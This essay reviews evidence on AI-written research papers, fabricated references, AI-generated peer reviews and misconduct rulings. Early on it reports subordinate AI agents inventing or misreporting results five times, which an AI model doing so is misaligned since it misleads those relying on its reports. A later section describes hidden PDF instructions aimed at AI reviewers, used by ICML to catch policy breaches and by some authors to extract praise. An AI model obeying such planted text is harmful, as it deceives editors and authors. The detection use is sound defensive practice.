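In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose reviewers who knew far more than ordinary referees. They took two papers that different research groups had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI credits and access to rented processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. One agent paper received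 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other received 1, a strong rejection.

Both papers reported genuine results, but their arguments were hollow. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results in the final versions. Five times a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent caught it. However, the agents dropped their best ideas after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and then presented the failures as substantial findings. One reviewer called this "proof by example".

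Reviewers probably didn't need inside knowledge to reject the two papers. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, and over fifteen rounds of revision that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that some of the examples were hand-picked. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

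The human reviewers' expertise seems to have made them surer of what mattered. They had spent months on the same questions and could presumably tell at once that the agents had not run a serious test. The AI reviewer mostly rated the drafts as weak rejections and listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A different AI tool even recommended accepting some early drafts.

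The low scores have other possible explanations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They did not grade a human stranger's answer to the same question, and no outside experts graded the agents' papers blind. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that their core team is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The AI reviewer's rejections are hard to interpret because it never saw a good paper, which it might also have rejected. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, so they are less likely to be due to one model or its software.

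The experiment included no invented data, so it also did not test whether inside knowledge helps detect it. Having watched the work, as a supervisor does, would probably help more with that than knowing the question.

### What carries over to real peer review

Human referees should also have difficulty finding invented data, because the difficulty comes from what reviewers see, and human referees usually see the same pages as AI reviewers. Liu and colleagues describe an audit in which accuracy in detecting methodological problems was 54% from manuscripts alone and 82% with records of how the agent had worked.

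The acceptance rates in BadScientist should not carry over directly to other settings. They come from three older models that read each paper once, without searching the literature or running code, and with no editor or replies from authors. Current models or expert referees might do much better. However, the experiment roughly matches review at a journal whose referees paste manuscripts into a chatbot and copy out the score.

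Human reviewers may also detect more in experiments than they would at a journal, where referees normally assume that authors are honest. Gao's reviewers knew that some of the abstracts were fake, and a reviewer with an integrity checklist has been told to look for problems.

Most experiments also allow only one attempt, whereas authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Reviewers are inconsistent enough to make resubmitting worthwhile. Kirgis and colleagues report that in 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. If referees accept a given hollow paper only 20% of the time, and its author sends it to four conferences that decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 59%. An AI system can rewrite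 the paper between attempts to address the previous reviewers' objections, which may raise the chance further.

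## AI-written and flawed papers that passed review in real venues

Papers accepted by conferences and journals show what reviewers accept in ordinary conditions, which experiments such as BadScientist can only suggest. Reviewers accept some sound AI-written work, accept some hollow work, and often fail to check references. These are three separate conclusions, though critics often cite the papers together as proof that peer review cannot cope with AI. Hollow content and fabricated references can occur independently, so a paper with a fabricated reference may still report a careful experiment.

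### An AI-written paper at a workshop

The best-documented case involves the AI Scientist-v2, the successor to the Sakana AI agent that Beel and colleagues tested. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three manuscripts written by the system to a workshop on negative results at the 2025 ICLR conference. The organisers and ICLR's leaders had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

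One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised beforehand, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

No human edited the text, code or figures, but the team picked three of the roughly forty ideas the system proposed, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. The system's success rate was therefore lower than one in three. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. An ordinary author who submitted three papers to that workshop could expect about two acceptances.

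The paper tested whether adding a penalty during training helps neural networks handle new combinations of familiar elements. It reported that the penalty did not help on artificial arithmetic problems. The reviewers liked the clear negative result but asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work and for tests on other kinds of network.

The team's own inspection found more faults. The training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the networks had already seen many of the supposedly new problems. A reader could discover the overlap only from the code. In the paper itself, one caption misinterpreted a graph, and another graph contradicted a claim in the text. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one reviewer's summary described the wrong part. Neither of the two reviews that the team published mentions the faulty caption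 or the contradictory graph.

This paper is hard to classify as sound or hollow. The system ran real experiments and drew a modest conclusion, but the overlap weakens the test supporting that conclusion. Yamada and colleagues considered the paper technically sound, borderline for the workshop and not good enough for a main conference. They had an interest in judging it sound, though they also published the evidence against that judgement. Nobody seems to have inspected the code of the 40 other submissions, so the same fault may have been common among them.

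In May 2025 the start-up Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its agent Zochi for the main proceedings. According to the company, people made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed small errors. This is a company's account of one chosen paper, but lenient workshop reviewing cannot explain the acceptance, because the main proceedings are more selective.

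### A conference for AI authors

In October 2025 a group based mainly at Stanford held Agents4Science, an online conference where every paper had an AI system as its first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the other 253. A human expert then read each of the 79 best-scoring papers without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

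Everyone knew that AI had done much of the work, so the acceptances show that experts will approve openly AI-written papers. An economics professor said the results of one paper, which simulated a job market, were "well supported". Authors had to state how much AI contributed at each stage. Papers that AI produced almost entirely, from hypothesis to manuscript, made up 23% of submissions but 15% of acceptances. Human work therefore seems to have improved the papers, although authors who put in more effort may also have had better ideas.

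The AI reviewers were uneven. On a six-point scale, GPT-5's scores differed from the human experts' by 0.91 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human who read it suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable ones. But the AI reviewers did catch contradictions within papers, such as an abstract and a results section that named different genes as the best predictor of a disease's course.

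The organisers also ran an automatic search for every reference, which flagged at least one as possibly invented in 56% of the complete submissions. They do not report checking all the flags by hand, so the share that actually contained one was probably lower.

### References that lead nowhere

Fabricated references also appear in papers that went through normal review. After NeurIPS 2025, the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted papers. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, though the article also gives the number of papers as 51. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

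Some of the invented references contained obvious placeholders. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname", and several had preprint numbers ending in XXXX. One paper contained at least 13 invented references. Other references cited real papers but gave the wrong authors or title. GPTZero sells reference checks, so it gains from finding problems, but it published the whole list and anyone can check the entries.

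In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) quotes the NeurIPS board as saying that it instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag such references, and that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. For instance, an author might have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the entry. That explanation is plausible for a single garbled entry but less convincing for the paper with at least 13, most of which match no real title or authors.

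Academic researchers have made similar counts at other conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers the related conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and *GhostCite* (2026) covers eight conferences on AI and computer security.

| Accepted papers | Papers checked | Papers with a fabricated or untraceable reference |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) |
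| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 486 (0.9%) |

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports fabricated references in 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 computing education conference, so the problem extends beyond AI research.

The rates in the table depend on the method. Sakai and colleagues looked only at references that mentioned their own field's venues or arXiv, so their counts are minimums. Software searched several databases for each reference's title, and the researchers checked the unmatched titles by hand. Of the 2,950 papers the software flagged, 295 contained a fabricated reference, so a conference that relied on the software alone would have been wrong about nine in ten. Among papers with four or more unmatched titles, 77% contained a fabricated reference.

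Another reason Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties is that authors may copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. *GhostCite* supports this, having found the same faulty reference in 16 accepted papers. It also describes a 2022 security paper that cites a non-existent conference paper, which shows that untraceable references existed before ChatGPT.

To allow for such older errors, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared the share of unmatched references over time. They tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers. The share with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. They attribute the excess to AI, which gives an estimate of about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025, though their method cannot identify which ones. The rise was steeper in fields and papers with more signs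 of AI writing, which makes the attribution more credible.

Zhao and colleagues then checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references. They estimate that 85% of the fabricated references were still there after reviewers, editors and authors had worked on the papers.

This is strong evidence that reviewers do not look references up, but much weaker evidence that they accept papers without substance. Most affected papers had only a few bad references among many good ones. If a chatbot had invented one of eighty references in Ruiz's paper on coated steel, the weight loss she measured in her sixty plates would be the same. However, the rate of fabricated references was about 4.5 times as high in preprints that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, so fabricated references do tend to accompany other faults.

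Software can find suspect references quickly, and organisers have started to use it before acceptance. ICLR checked the references in all submissions to its 2026 conference against databases and the web. The system raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English. At least three people therefore examined each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. This takes a lot of labour, but it catches problems reviewers have missed, and it does not require anyone to know whether AI wrote the text.

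### Formulaic papers from public health data

Readers can easily identify invented references by checking each one. Some papers with little substance look acceptable on their own, and the problem is visible only to someone who reads many of them together.

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on the health, diet and blood chemistry of thousands of Americans. In *PLOS Biology* in 2025, Suchak, Spick and colleagues examined 341 papers that each linked one factor in this survey to one disease. An average of four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. Many used only some of the available years of data without explanation.

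Such a paper has real data and a correct calculation, but researchers can test many pairs of variables and write up those that seem to work. If they test 200 blood measurements that are unrelated to depression, and accept any link that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about ten will pass although none is real. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple testing to 28 published links with depression, and only 13 remained statistically significant.

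Reviewers of these papers saw one hypothesis, one dataset and one significant result, but not the pairs that the authors had tried and dropped or the similar manuscripts at other journals. They could still have asked why the authors expected the link and why they left out some years.

Nobody has shown how many of these papers AI wrote. The growth started in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and paper mills can follow a template without it. A chatbot makes the template quicker to fill in and the wording harder to recognise, which probably explains some of the later growth. The papers are good evidence that reviewers accept weak work with sound data, but much weaker evidence about AI.

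### Reviews written by AI

A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and submits its answer as the review is unlikely to notice missing years of data or a made-up title. In November 2025 Pangram analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, as *Nature* reported. The conference received 76,139 reviews, so 21% is about 16,000. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), more than half of the reviews showed some sign of AI use, while a similar test of the 2022 conference found nearly all the reviews human-written. Only 9% of the papers submitted in 2026 had more than half AI text, so reviewers seem to have relied on AI for their writing more than authors did.

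Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, tried to measure the trend by training a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on imitations by one AI model, then running it on later reviews.

| Year | ICLR reviews classed as AI-generated | *Nature Communications* reviews classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
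| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

The journal was about a year behind the conference. Its 2025 figure comes from 50 of 406 reviews, so the true share could easily be a few points higher or lower. The near-zero rates before 2024 suggest that the detector rarely mistakes human reviews for AI ones. But a detector trained on one model may miss text from others, and Karr's experiment suggests that both this detector and Pangram may flag reviews that a chatbot only polished.

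A review containing AI text can still be good, and participants in the AAAI trial preferred the AI reviews in some respects. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. AAAI labelled each AI review, so editors knew which reviews were AI-written. An editor who receives an unlabelled AI review thinks they have a human opinion when they don't. Because AI reviews overlap so much, three of them may give the editor little more than one opinion.

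### What conferences did to reviewers

ICML, another leading machine learning conference, divided its 2026 reviewers into two groups. One could use AI to understand papers and polish reviews, and the other agreed not to use it. ICML did not assign reviewers to the second group if they strongly preferred the first (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

ICML's organisers then hid text in the PDF of every submission, where human readers would not see it, instructing any AI system to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a human was very unlikely to write both by accident. Someone also checked each flagged review by hand. Authors have used the same technique to win praise from AI reviewers, and the organisers of Agents4Science caught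 it in two papers.

ICML caught 506 reviewers from the stricter group, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It deleted the reviews, removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs, and rejected 497 papers. Each ICML submission had a designated author who had to review other papers in return, and Agarwal and colleagues trace the rejected papers to 398 of these people.

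The penalty also fell on co-authors. If Hale had been the designated reviewer for Ruiz's paper and had used a chatbot to review for ICML, the conference would have rejected the paper whatever its merits. Like arXiv's joint suspensions, this gives authors a reason to watch each other, though a doctoral candidate can hardly supervise a professor's reviewing. ICML's general rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, go further and allow the conference to reject every submission on which an offending reviewer is an author.

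The evidence of a breach was unusually good, since these reviewers had agreed to use no AI and their reviews contained the phrases. But the organisers say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The method also finds only reviewers who give a chatbot the PDF and copy its output, and anyone who knows about the hidden text can remove it.

ICLR focused on the quality of reviews. During the review period, ICLR (2025) warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected. It ran two detectors on all reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, which ones both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. The chairs considered this when reporting low-quality reviews, and ICLR is removing repeat offenders from its reviewer pool. This approach does not penalise a reviewer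 who reached a sound judgement and had AI write it up, but busy chairs must recognise a bad review, which is harder than finding two odd phrases.

It is too early to know whether either approach changes behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found good documentation of the new rules but little direct evidence of how people adapt to them.

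### How often hollow papers passed before 2023

Reviewers accepted some hollow work before AI, but nobody has measured well how much, so it is unclear whether AI has made them accept more. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE began removing more than 120 nonsense papers that a program called SCIgen had assembled from stock phrases. In 2023 Hindawi, an open-access publisher, retracted more than 8,000 articles, many of which had appeared before ChatGPT. In Godlee's 1998 experiment, reviewers missed most of the faults planted in a paper.

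These cases show that peer review was never a reliable filter, but they can't be used to estimate how often flawed papers pass. Publishers retract papers that somebody has complained about or investigated, so the number of retractions depends on which papers attract suspicion as well as on how many are flawed. Faulty references are an exception, because Zhao and colleagues could apply the same test to papers from before and after 2023, and they found a clear increase.

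To compare whole papers fairly, experts would need to check the data, code and argument of papers accepted at the same conference in, say, 2019 and 2025, without knowing each paper's year. If 5% of the older papers and 10% of the newer ones were hollow, they would need to check about 430 from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 hours a paper, that is more than 10,000 hours. Fewer authors shared their data and code in 2019, and those who did were probably more careful than average, so the older papers might look better than they were.

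## Misconduct cases and court rulings

Since 2025, several examination boards, misconduct boards and courts have decided cases about AI in papers and theses. They have to give reasons for their decisions, whereas peer reviewers seldom have to explain in public why they believed a paper. Most of the cases centred on fabricated references. The decisions differ on how careless an author must be for an error to count as misconduct, and on how sure the decision-makers must be to find it.

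### Three rulings by the Dutch Council of State

In the Netherlands a faculty's examination board decides whether a student has committed fraud. The student can appeal to a board within the university, and then to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In the summer of 2026 the Council ruled on three AI cases, one about a master's thesis and two about course papers. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* compares the three rulings.

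An examiner in Groningen suspected that a marketing student had used AI in his thesis and reported it. The student admitted that his reference list contained sources that did not exist, and said that ChatGPT had changed the entries when he asked it to check and tidy the list at the last stage. According to the appeal decision by the University of Groningen (2026), the examination board cancelled his results for the thesis course and barred him from it for a year, which also meant he could not graduate with honours. The board argued that examiners grade the reference list, that some of the invented sources also appeared in the main text, and that a few of these were the only support for a claim. It considered earlier drafts irrelevant because examiners grade only the final version. The university's appeals board agreed. It had found faulty references in a version from two weeks before the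 final one, so it did not believe that the errors arose at the last moment.

On 12 August 2026 the Council of State overturned the decision. Eight of the eleven disputed references matched real sources in an earlier version of the list, according to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026). The judge searched for the other three, which Dutch judges rarely do, and found a suitable article by the named author from the right year for each. The student's supervisor had emailed him one of those articles. The Council held that a wrong reference is not automatically fraud, and that a board must weigh the number and seriousness of the errors and the student's explanation. The university must now grade the thesis, almost fourteen months after the student submitted it, and the examiner may lower the mark for carelessness.

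The faculty may well grade only the final version, but the drafts were evidence of how the errors got into it. The eight matches are strong evidence for the student's account. The judge's searches are weaker evidence, since a productive author will often have published something suitable in any given year. None of this shows that the student had read the articles.

The second student, on a master's programme in media and business in Rotterdam, ran out of time and used AI to compile the reference lists for two papers. Her programme allowed AI only if students submitted a declaration of their prompts and what they had used from the answers. She submitted no declaration with the first paper and an incomplete one with the second. She argued that the main text was accurate, but the Council ruled against her, holding that a reference list is a full part of the work.

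Much of the difference lies in what the AI had to work with. In Groningen the student already had a list and asked ChatGPT to reorganise it, whereas in Rotterdam the AI produced the list, so nothing showed which sources the student had consulted. The Council did not consider whether the Groningen student was allowed to use AI to reorganise the list, so students elsewhere can't safely treat the ruling as permission.

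The third student, who was studying European law in Maastricht, denied using AI. Her case is apparently the one that the university's appeals board decided in March (Maastricht University, 2026). The faculty found that three of the four sources she cited did not exist as cited, although press accounts give the figure as three of her four assignments. One citation gave the year, journal and issue number of a real article but the title of a different one. When the examiner asked for the sources, she could not produce them as cited. She blamed her dyslexia. The faculty accepted that dyslexia can lead people to swap words and digits, but the appeals board found that dyslexia could not explain errors such as titles that did not match the journal.

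She also told the Council that she had been short of time and had a poor internet connection, so she had relied on memory and incomplete notes. She handed in the notes, but the judge could not find the errors in them. Linthorst (2026) writes in *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* that there was no conclusive evidence, but that the judge considered fraud the best explanation. She lost the appeal. As a penalty, the faculty had cancelled all her results for the course and excluded her from the resit.

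This reasoning is open to criticism because the Council requires proof of fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and the best available explanation may still be doubtful. The university's board had the same difficulty, since it wrote that the faculty had shown AI use "with high probability" and then found fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Still, the garbled citations, the failure to produce the sources and the unhelpful notes all support the same conclusion.

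### A finding without invented references

In another Maastricht decision, made within a day of that one, the board found AI use proven although no references were false. Turnitin, a company whose software universities use to check student work, had put the probability that AI wrote a constitutional law paper at 100%. The student denied it. The board at Maastricht University (2026) rejected her appeal, but held that even a score of 100% cannot decide a case by itself, and that the university must consider it together with concrete facts that others can verify.

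The faculty also cited as evidence that her written English was far better than her spoken English, that she could not explain central concepts and arguments in the paper, and that its structure seemed mechanical and generic. She replied that the first conversation was more than a month after the assignment, that she was under stress, and that writers have time to choose their words. The board accepted that she could not be expected to reproduce every phrase after a month, but thought she should have been able to explain the main ideas.

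The two kinds of evidence can be combined arithmetically. In the earlier example of 1,000 theses, 20 of which contained AI drafting, the detector flagged 28 authors, 18 of whom had used AI. A flagged author was therefore 64% likely to have used AI, which meets the balance of probabilities but falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If authors who had AI draft the text are eight times as likely as others to be unable to explain it, a flagged author who can't explain the text is 94% likely to have used AI. If they are three times as likely, the figure is 84%. Nobody on the board had measured such a ratio. The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and an anxious student who writes careful, formal English might do badly on both tests.

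"Mechanical and generic" is the weakest item on the faculty's list. Many first drafts by law students would fit that description.

### Researchers before national boards

In May 2025, Denmark's national board for research misconduct ruled unanimously against Hans Bonde, a sport historian and professor at the University of Copenhagen. The decision became widely known only in August 2026, when the newspaper *Kristeligt Dagblad* obtained it through an access request. B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that Bonde had included fictitious text and a fictitious source in ten places in the introduction to a research article. He did not dispute this. The board concluded that he had constructed them by using AI and had acted with at least gross negligence. This was its first misconduct finding in an AI case, and University Post, the Copenhagen university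 newspaper, notes that the ruling could influence how the research community assesses similar errors.

Bonde admits the errors but denies that they amount to misconduct. He calls the passages "absurd" and says they could do no harm because readers could see they were fictitious. He adds that he had not used AI in research before. His argument is a reasonable defence against deceit, because someone who wanted to deceive readers would probably invent believable sources. But an author should notice absurd passages on a single reading, so it is a poor defence against negligence. His complaint about the decision failed because it offered no new information. The university will not say whether the ruling had consequences for him, which it regards as a personnel matter. He had retired shortly before the ruling.

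A Swedish case, by contrast, ended in dismissal. Complainants alleged that *The AI Paradox*, a book by Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, contained references invented by AI and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The national board dismissed the case, as Retraction Watch reported in *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (September 2026). The alleged errors had passed through editing at an academic publisher, Princeton University Press. The dismissal does not establish that every reference is correct, and the claim that Dignum used AI remains an allegation.

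Norwegian universities have investigated similar complaints, and researchers who lose can appeal to a national body, Granskingsutvalget. In one case from health and social studies, an institution's integrity board concluded in April 2025 that a researcher and a doctoral candidate had committed misconduct over fictitious references. That finding was appealed (Granskingsutvalget, 2026). Another appeal came from a professor who was also a doctoral candidate's main supervisor (Granskingsutvalget, 2026). Another college had warned the library at the professor's institution about a published article. The librarians could not trace one of its references, and spot checks found two more untraceable references.

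Both Norwegian complaints involved a doctoral candidate and a senior colleague, as did a University of Hong Kong paper on fertility that was criticised in November 2025 for citing publications that did not exist. Its corresponding author, a professor, said that a doctoral student had used AI on the references. As with Hale and Ruiz, the senior person has the authority and the junior one has probably handled the reference list. A board that holds each author responsible for the whole paper can find against both, but it must still decide whether a supervisor who trusted a student's list was grossly negligent.

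### What each legal test asks

Danish law defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a person commits intentionally or through gross negligence in planning, carrying out or reporting research. Swedish law uses almost the same definition. Norwegian law also covers other serious breaches of recognised ethical norms, so hidden AI drafting would be easier to punish there if the board considers it serious enough. The American rule requires that a researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

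None of these tests treats AI drafting alone as misconduct or requires proof that the author lied. Gross negligence and recklessness differ, but both can cover an author who submits AI output without reading it. Resnik and colleagues would hold scientists responsible for fabrications by their AI agents, but thought such a misconduct charge would be unprecedented. The Danish ruling is close to a precedent, though it concerns passages and references, not experimental data.

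An invented reference is not obviously a "fabrication". ALLEA's definition covers made-up data and results, and a reference is neither in the ordinary sense. Bonde's case was easier because the board found fictitious text as well as fictitious sources, and a historian's account of what a source contains is close to being data. If Ruiz's paper cited a non-existent article for the general claim that salt water rusts steel, a board could reasonably call it only a serious error. If she cited one for the corrosion rate with which she compared her plates, "fabrication" would be a much more natural description.

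In Dutch student misconduct cases, the first question is whether the student's conduct made it impossible to assess their knowledge, understanding and skills. Maastricht University's rules do not require intent, but deliberate conduct is a reason for a heavier penalty. Dutch law allows a board of examiners to exclude a student from examinations for up to a year, and in serious cases the university can end the student's registration permanently. The board's penalties are meant to be educational, but the Council of State requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

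A Dutch student can lose a four-credit course without proof that the misconduct was deliberate, but the university must prove the misconduct itself beyond reasonable doubt. A US institution must show that a scientist was at least reckless, but only by a preponderance of the evidence, even though a finding could end the scientist's career. The higher standard of proof for students makes sense if the main risk is accusing an innocent person because of their prose style.

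The Groningen case involved eleven disputed references and the Copenhagen case ten fictitious passages with their sources, and both authors said that AI had produced the errors. The Groningen student could point to real articles that the AI had garbled, whereas Bonde's text and sources were both fictitious. A Danish board would probably also have treated the Groningen errors as less than gross negligence, though a student who asks a chatbot to check his references and then checks nothing himself is taking an obvious risk.

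### Theses in Dubai, Hebei and Bihar

The Dubai case began in December 2023, when a university's academic integrity officer told a master's student in international dispute resolution law that his thesis did not appear to be his own work. He had already passed his courses and examinations. An investigator concluded that he had used AI to generate parts of the thesis and had copied material without proper acknowledgement, and the university dismissed him. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that the student sued for reinstatement and 100,000 dirhams in compensation, and lost at three levels of court. The Court of Cassation issued the last ruling on 29 October 2026.

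The student argued that AI-text detectors are unreliable, but the court held that this did not invalidate the other evidence. An expert appointed by the Court of Appeal had found fabricated or inaccurate legal references, as well as judgments that did not exist or that the student had presented incorrectly. The student objected that the expert's task did not include checking references. The court considered such checks relevant to the integrity of the work.

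The court found misconduct largely because of the references, so it did not have to decide how much of the thesis AI had written. This was a sensible way to avoid a dispute about software, but the ground for the decision seems to have shifted. As Ali describes them, the original findings concerned AI text and unacknowledged copying. The result is probably right for a law thesis, where judgments are the main evidence, but students in other cases might object that a university should prove its original accusation.

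Internet users alleged that a 2026 doctoral graduate of the literature school at Hebei University, in northern China, had used AI to help generate a thesis on stone inscriptions from the Liao dynasty and had fabricated many references. According to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, the complaint also alleged false publishers' names, basic historical errors and sentence patterns typical of AI. On 9 October 2026 the university announced that it had set up a working group and begun an investigation, and China National Radio reported the announcement the next day. No finding appears to be public, so these remain allegations.

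If the investigation confirms the alleged faults, the thesis will have passed supervision, review and a defence with faults that outsiders could find by looking up the cited titles. Checking a few references before the defence would have taken an hour or so.

Patrika's *AI 'Copy-Paste' Lands PhD Students in Trouble* (2026) reports that B.R. Ambedkar Bihar University in Muzaffarpur, India, sent back dozens of doctoral theses in February. The headline attributes the rejections to AI and to the national regulator, but in the article the university's plagiarism cell says that software found more than 40% plagiarism. Plagiarism and AI drafting are different faults, and a plagiarism score of 40% is poor evidence of AI drafting because a chatbot's newly written paragraph may match no existing source. Patrika does not describe any examination of individual explanations.

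The university told the students to rewrite their theses from scratch. Most of the cases were in English, but Patrika notes that the software works better in English than in Hindi, so the small number of Hindi cases is weak evidence of how Hindi theses were written. As with the retests at Lanzhou, a lower score on a rewritten thesis would not show whether the student had done more than reword the text.

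### What can be proved

Fabricated references are easy to prove because the evidence is in the submitted work, the accused author can inspect it and reply, and two people who look up a reference will usually agree on whether it exists. An allegation of AI drafting rarely has any of these advantages, because fluent or formulaic prose has other explanations and detectors make mistakes.

A fabricated reference shows that the author either did not check the entry or knew it was false. It does not show that AI wrote the surrounding paragraph and, as the Groningen ruling shows, it may not even show that the author lacked a real source. The boards in Copenhagen and Rotterdam could establish AI use more easily because nobody disputed that an AI system had produced the false material. In the two Maastricht cases, the students denied it, and the boards had to infer it from a combination of facts.

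The law currently catches careless use of AI more reliably than extensive use. Suppose Ruiz had a chatbot draft her whole discussion section and replaced its invented references with real ones she had not read. No one could prove misconduct from the paper. If she instead wrote every word herself and let a chatbot format her reference list, she might face a hearing over three false entries. She would probably win if she had kept the list from before the formatting, so such records can protect honest authors.

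### Why known cases say little about frequency

The three Dutch rulings came in a year when AI writing was common. RTL Nieuws, a Dutch news broadcaster, analysed hundreds of master's theses from twelve universities and found that a chatbot had written at least part of nearly 60% of them, according to Vox's *RTL* (2026). That figure comes from text analysis and includes uses that a programme may allow, so it is not an estimate of fraud. But with AI use this common, appeals can hardly represent everyone who used it.

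A case becomes public only if the author leaves a visible error, someone notices it and complains, and the complaint reaches a body that issues decisions. In the Netherlands, the university asks the two sides to try to settle before the appeal hearing, and cases that settle leave no ruling. Students who accept a penalty, or whom the examination board clears at the first meeting, do not appear in the court's records either. Erasmus Magazine suggests that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt may also explain why few AI cases have reached the courts.

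National boards also see few cases. The Danish board received seven new cases in 2025 and decided eleven, finding misconduct in two, according to Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025*. It sent five cases back to research institutions as possible questionable research practice, a milder category that institutions handle themselves. Even a finding of misconduct can stay out of public view, as Bonde's did for fifteen months.

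An increase in cases would be equally hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 authors have AI draft their papers, 5% of them leave in a fabricated reference, someone checks the references in a tenth of those papers, and half of the resulting complaints end in a public decision. That yields two or three public cases. If people start checking 30% of the papers, the number rises to seven or eight, even though the authors have behaved as before.

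Checking references is a better guide than counting misconduct cases, because it can include papers that nobody has complained about. The share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands that cite non-existent publications has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026). This measures only one kind of careless work, and nobody has a comparable count of authors who checked their references but still could not explain the work they had signed.

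## Evidence on oral defences

Universities that distrust AI-text detectors often rely on the oral defence instead. King's College London warns in its guidance for research students (October 2023, updated April 2025) that AI can write plausible text that would be "difficult or impossible to defend in an oral examination" if a candidate used it without revision or reflection. Its example is a convincing literature review that is wrong, incomplete or biased. King's also expects that candidates whose AI use has compromised their authorship will probably be unable to answer the examiners' questions. Dobson (2023) made a stronger claim, writing of oral assessment in general that "Integrity is 100% assured".

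The warning about unrevised text is nearly true by definition, since people can hardly explain a text they have not thought about. But candidates usually have some weeks between submitting and defending a thesis, and can use them to study what the AI wrote. The claim about authorship is more doubtful, because a candidate can understand a chapter without having written it. Both claims also depend on examiners noticing weak answers and acting on them.

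### How often a defence changes the result

Few doctoral candidates fail the oral defence. DiscoverPhDs' *PhD Failure Rate* covers 26,076 people who sat a viva at 14 UK universities between 2006 and 2017, and about 96% of them passed. Of those who passed, 5% did not have to change the thesis, 79% had to make minor changes and 16% had to make major ones. Valerie Storey, in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, puts the failure rate at 1% to 3%.

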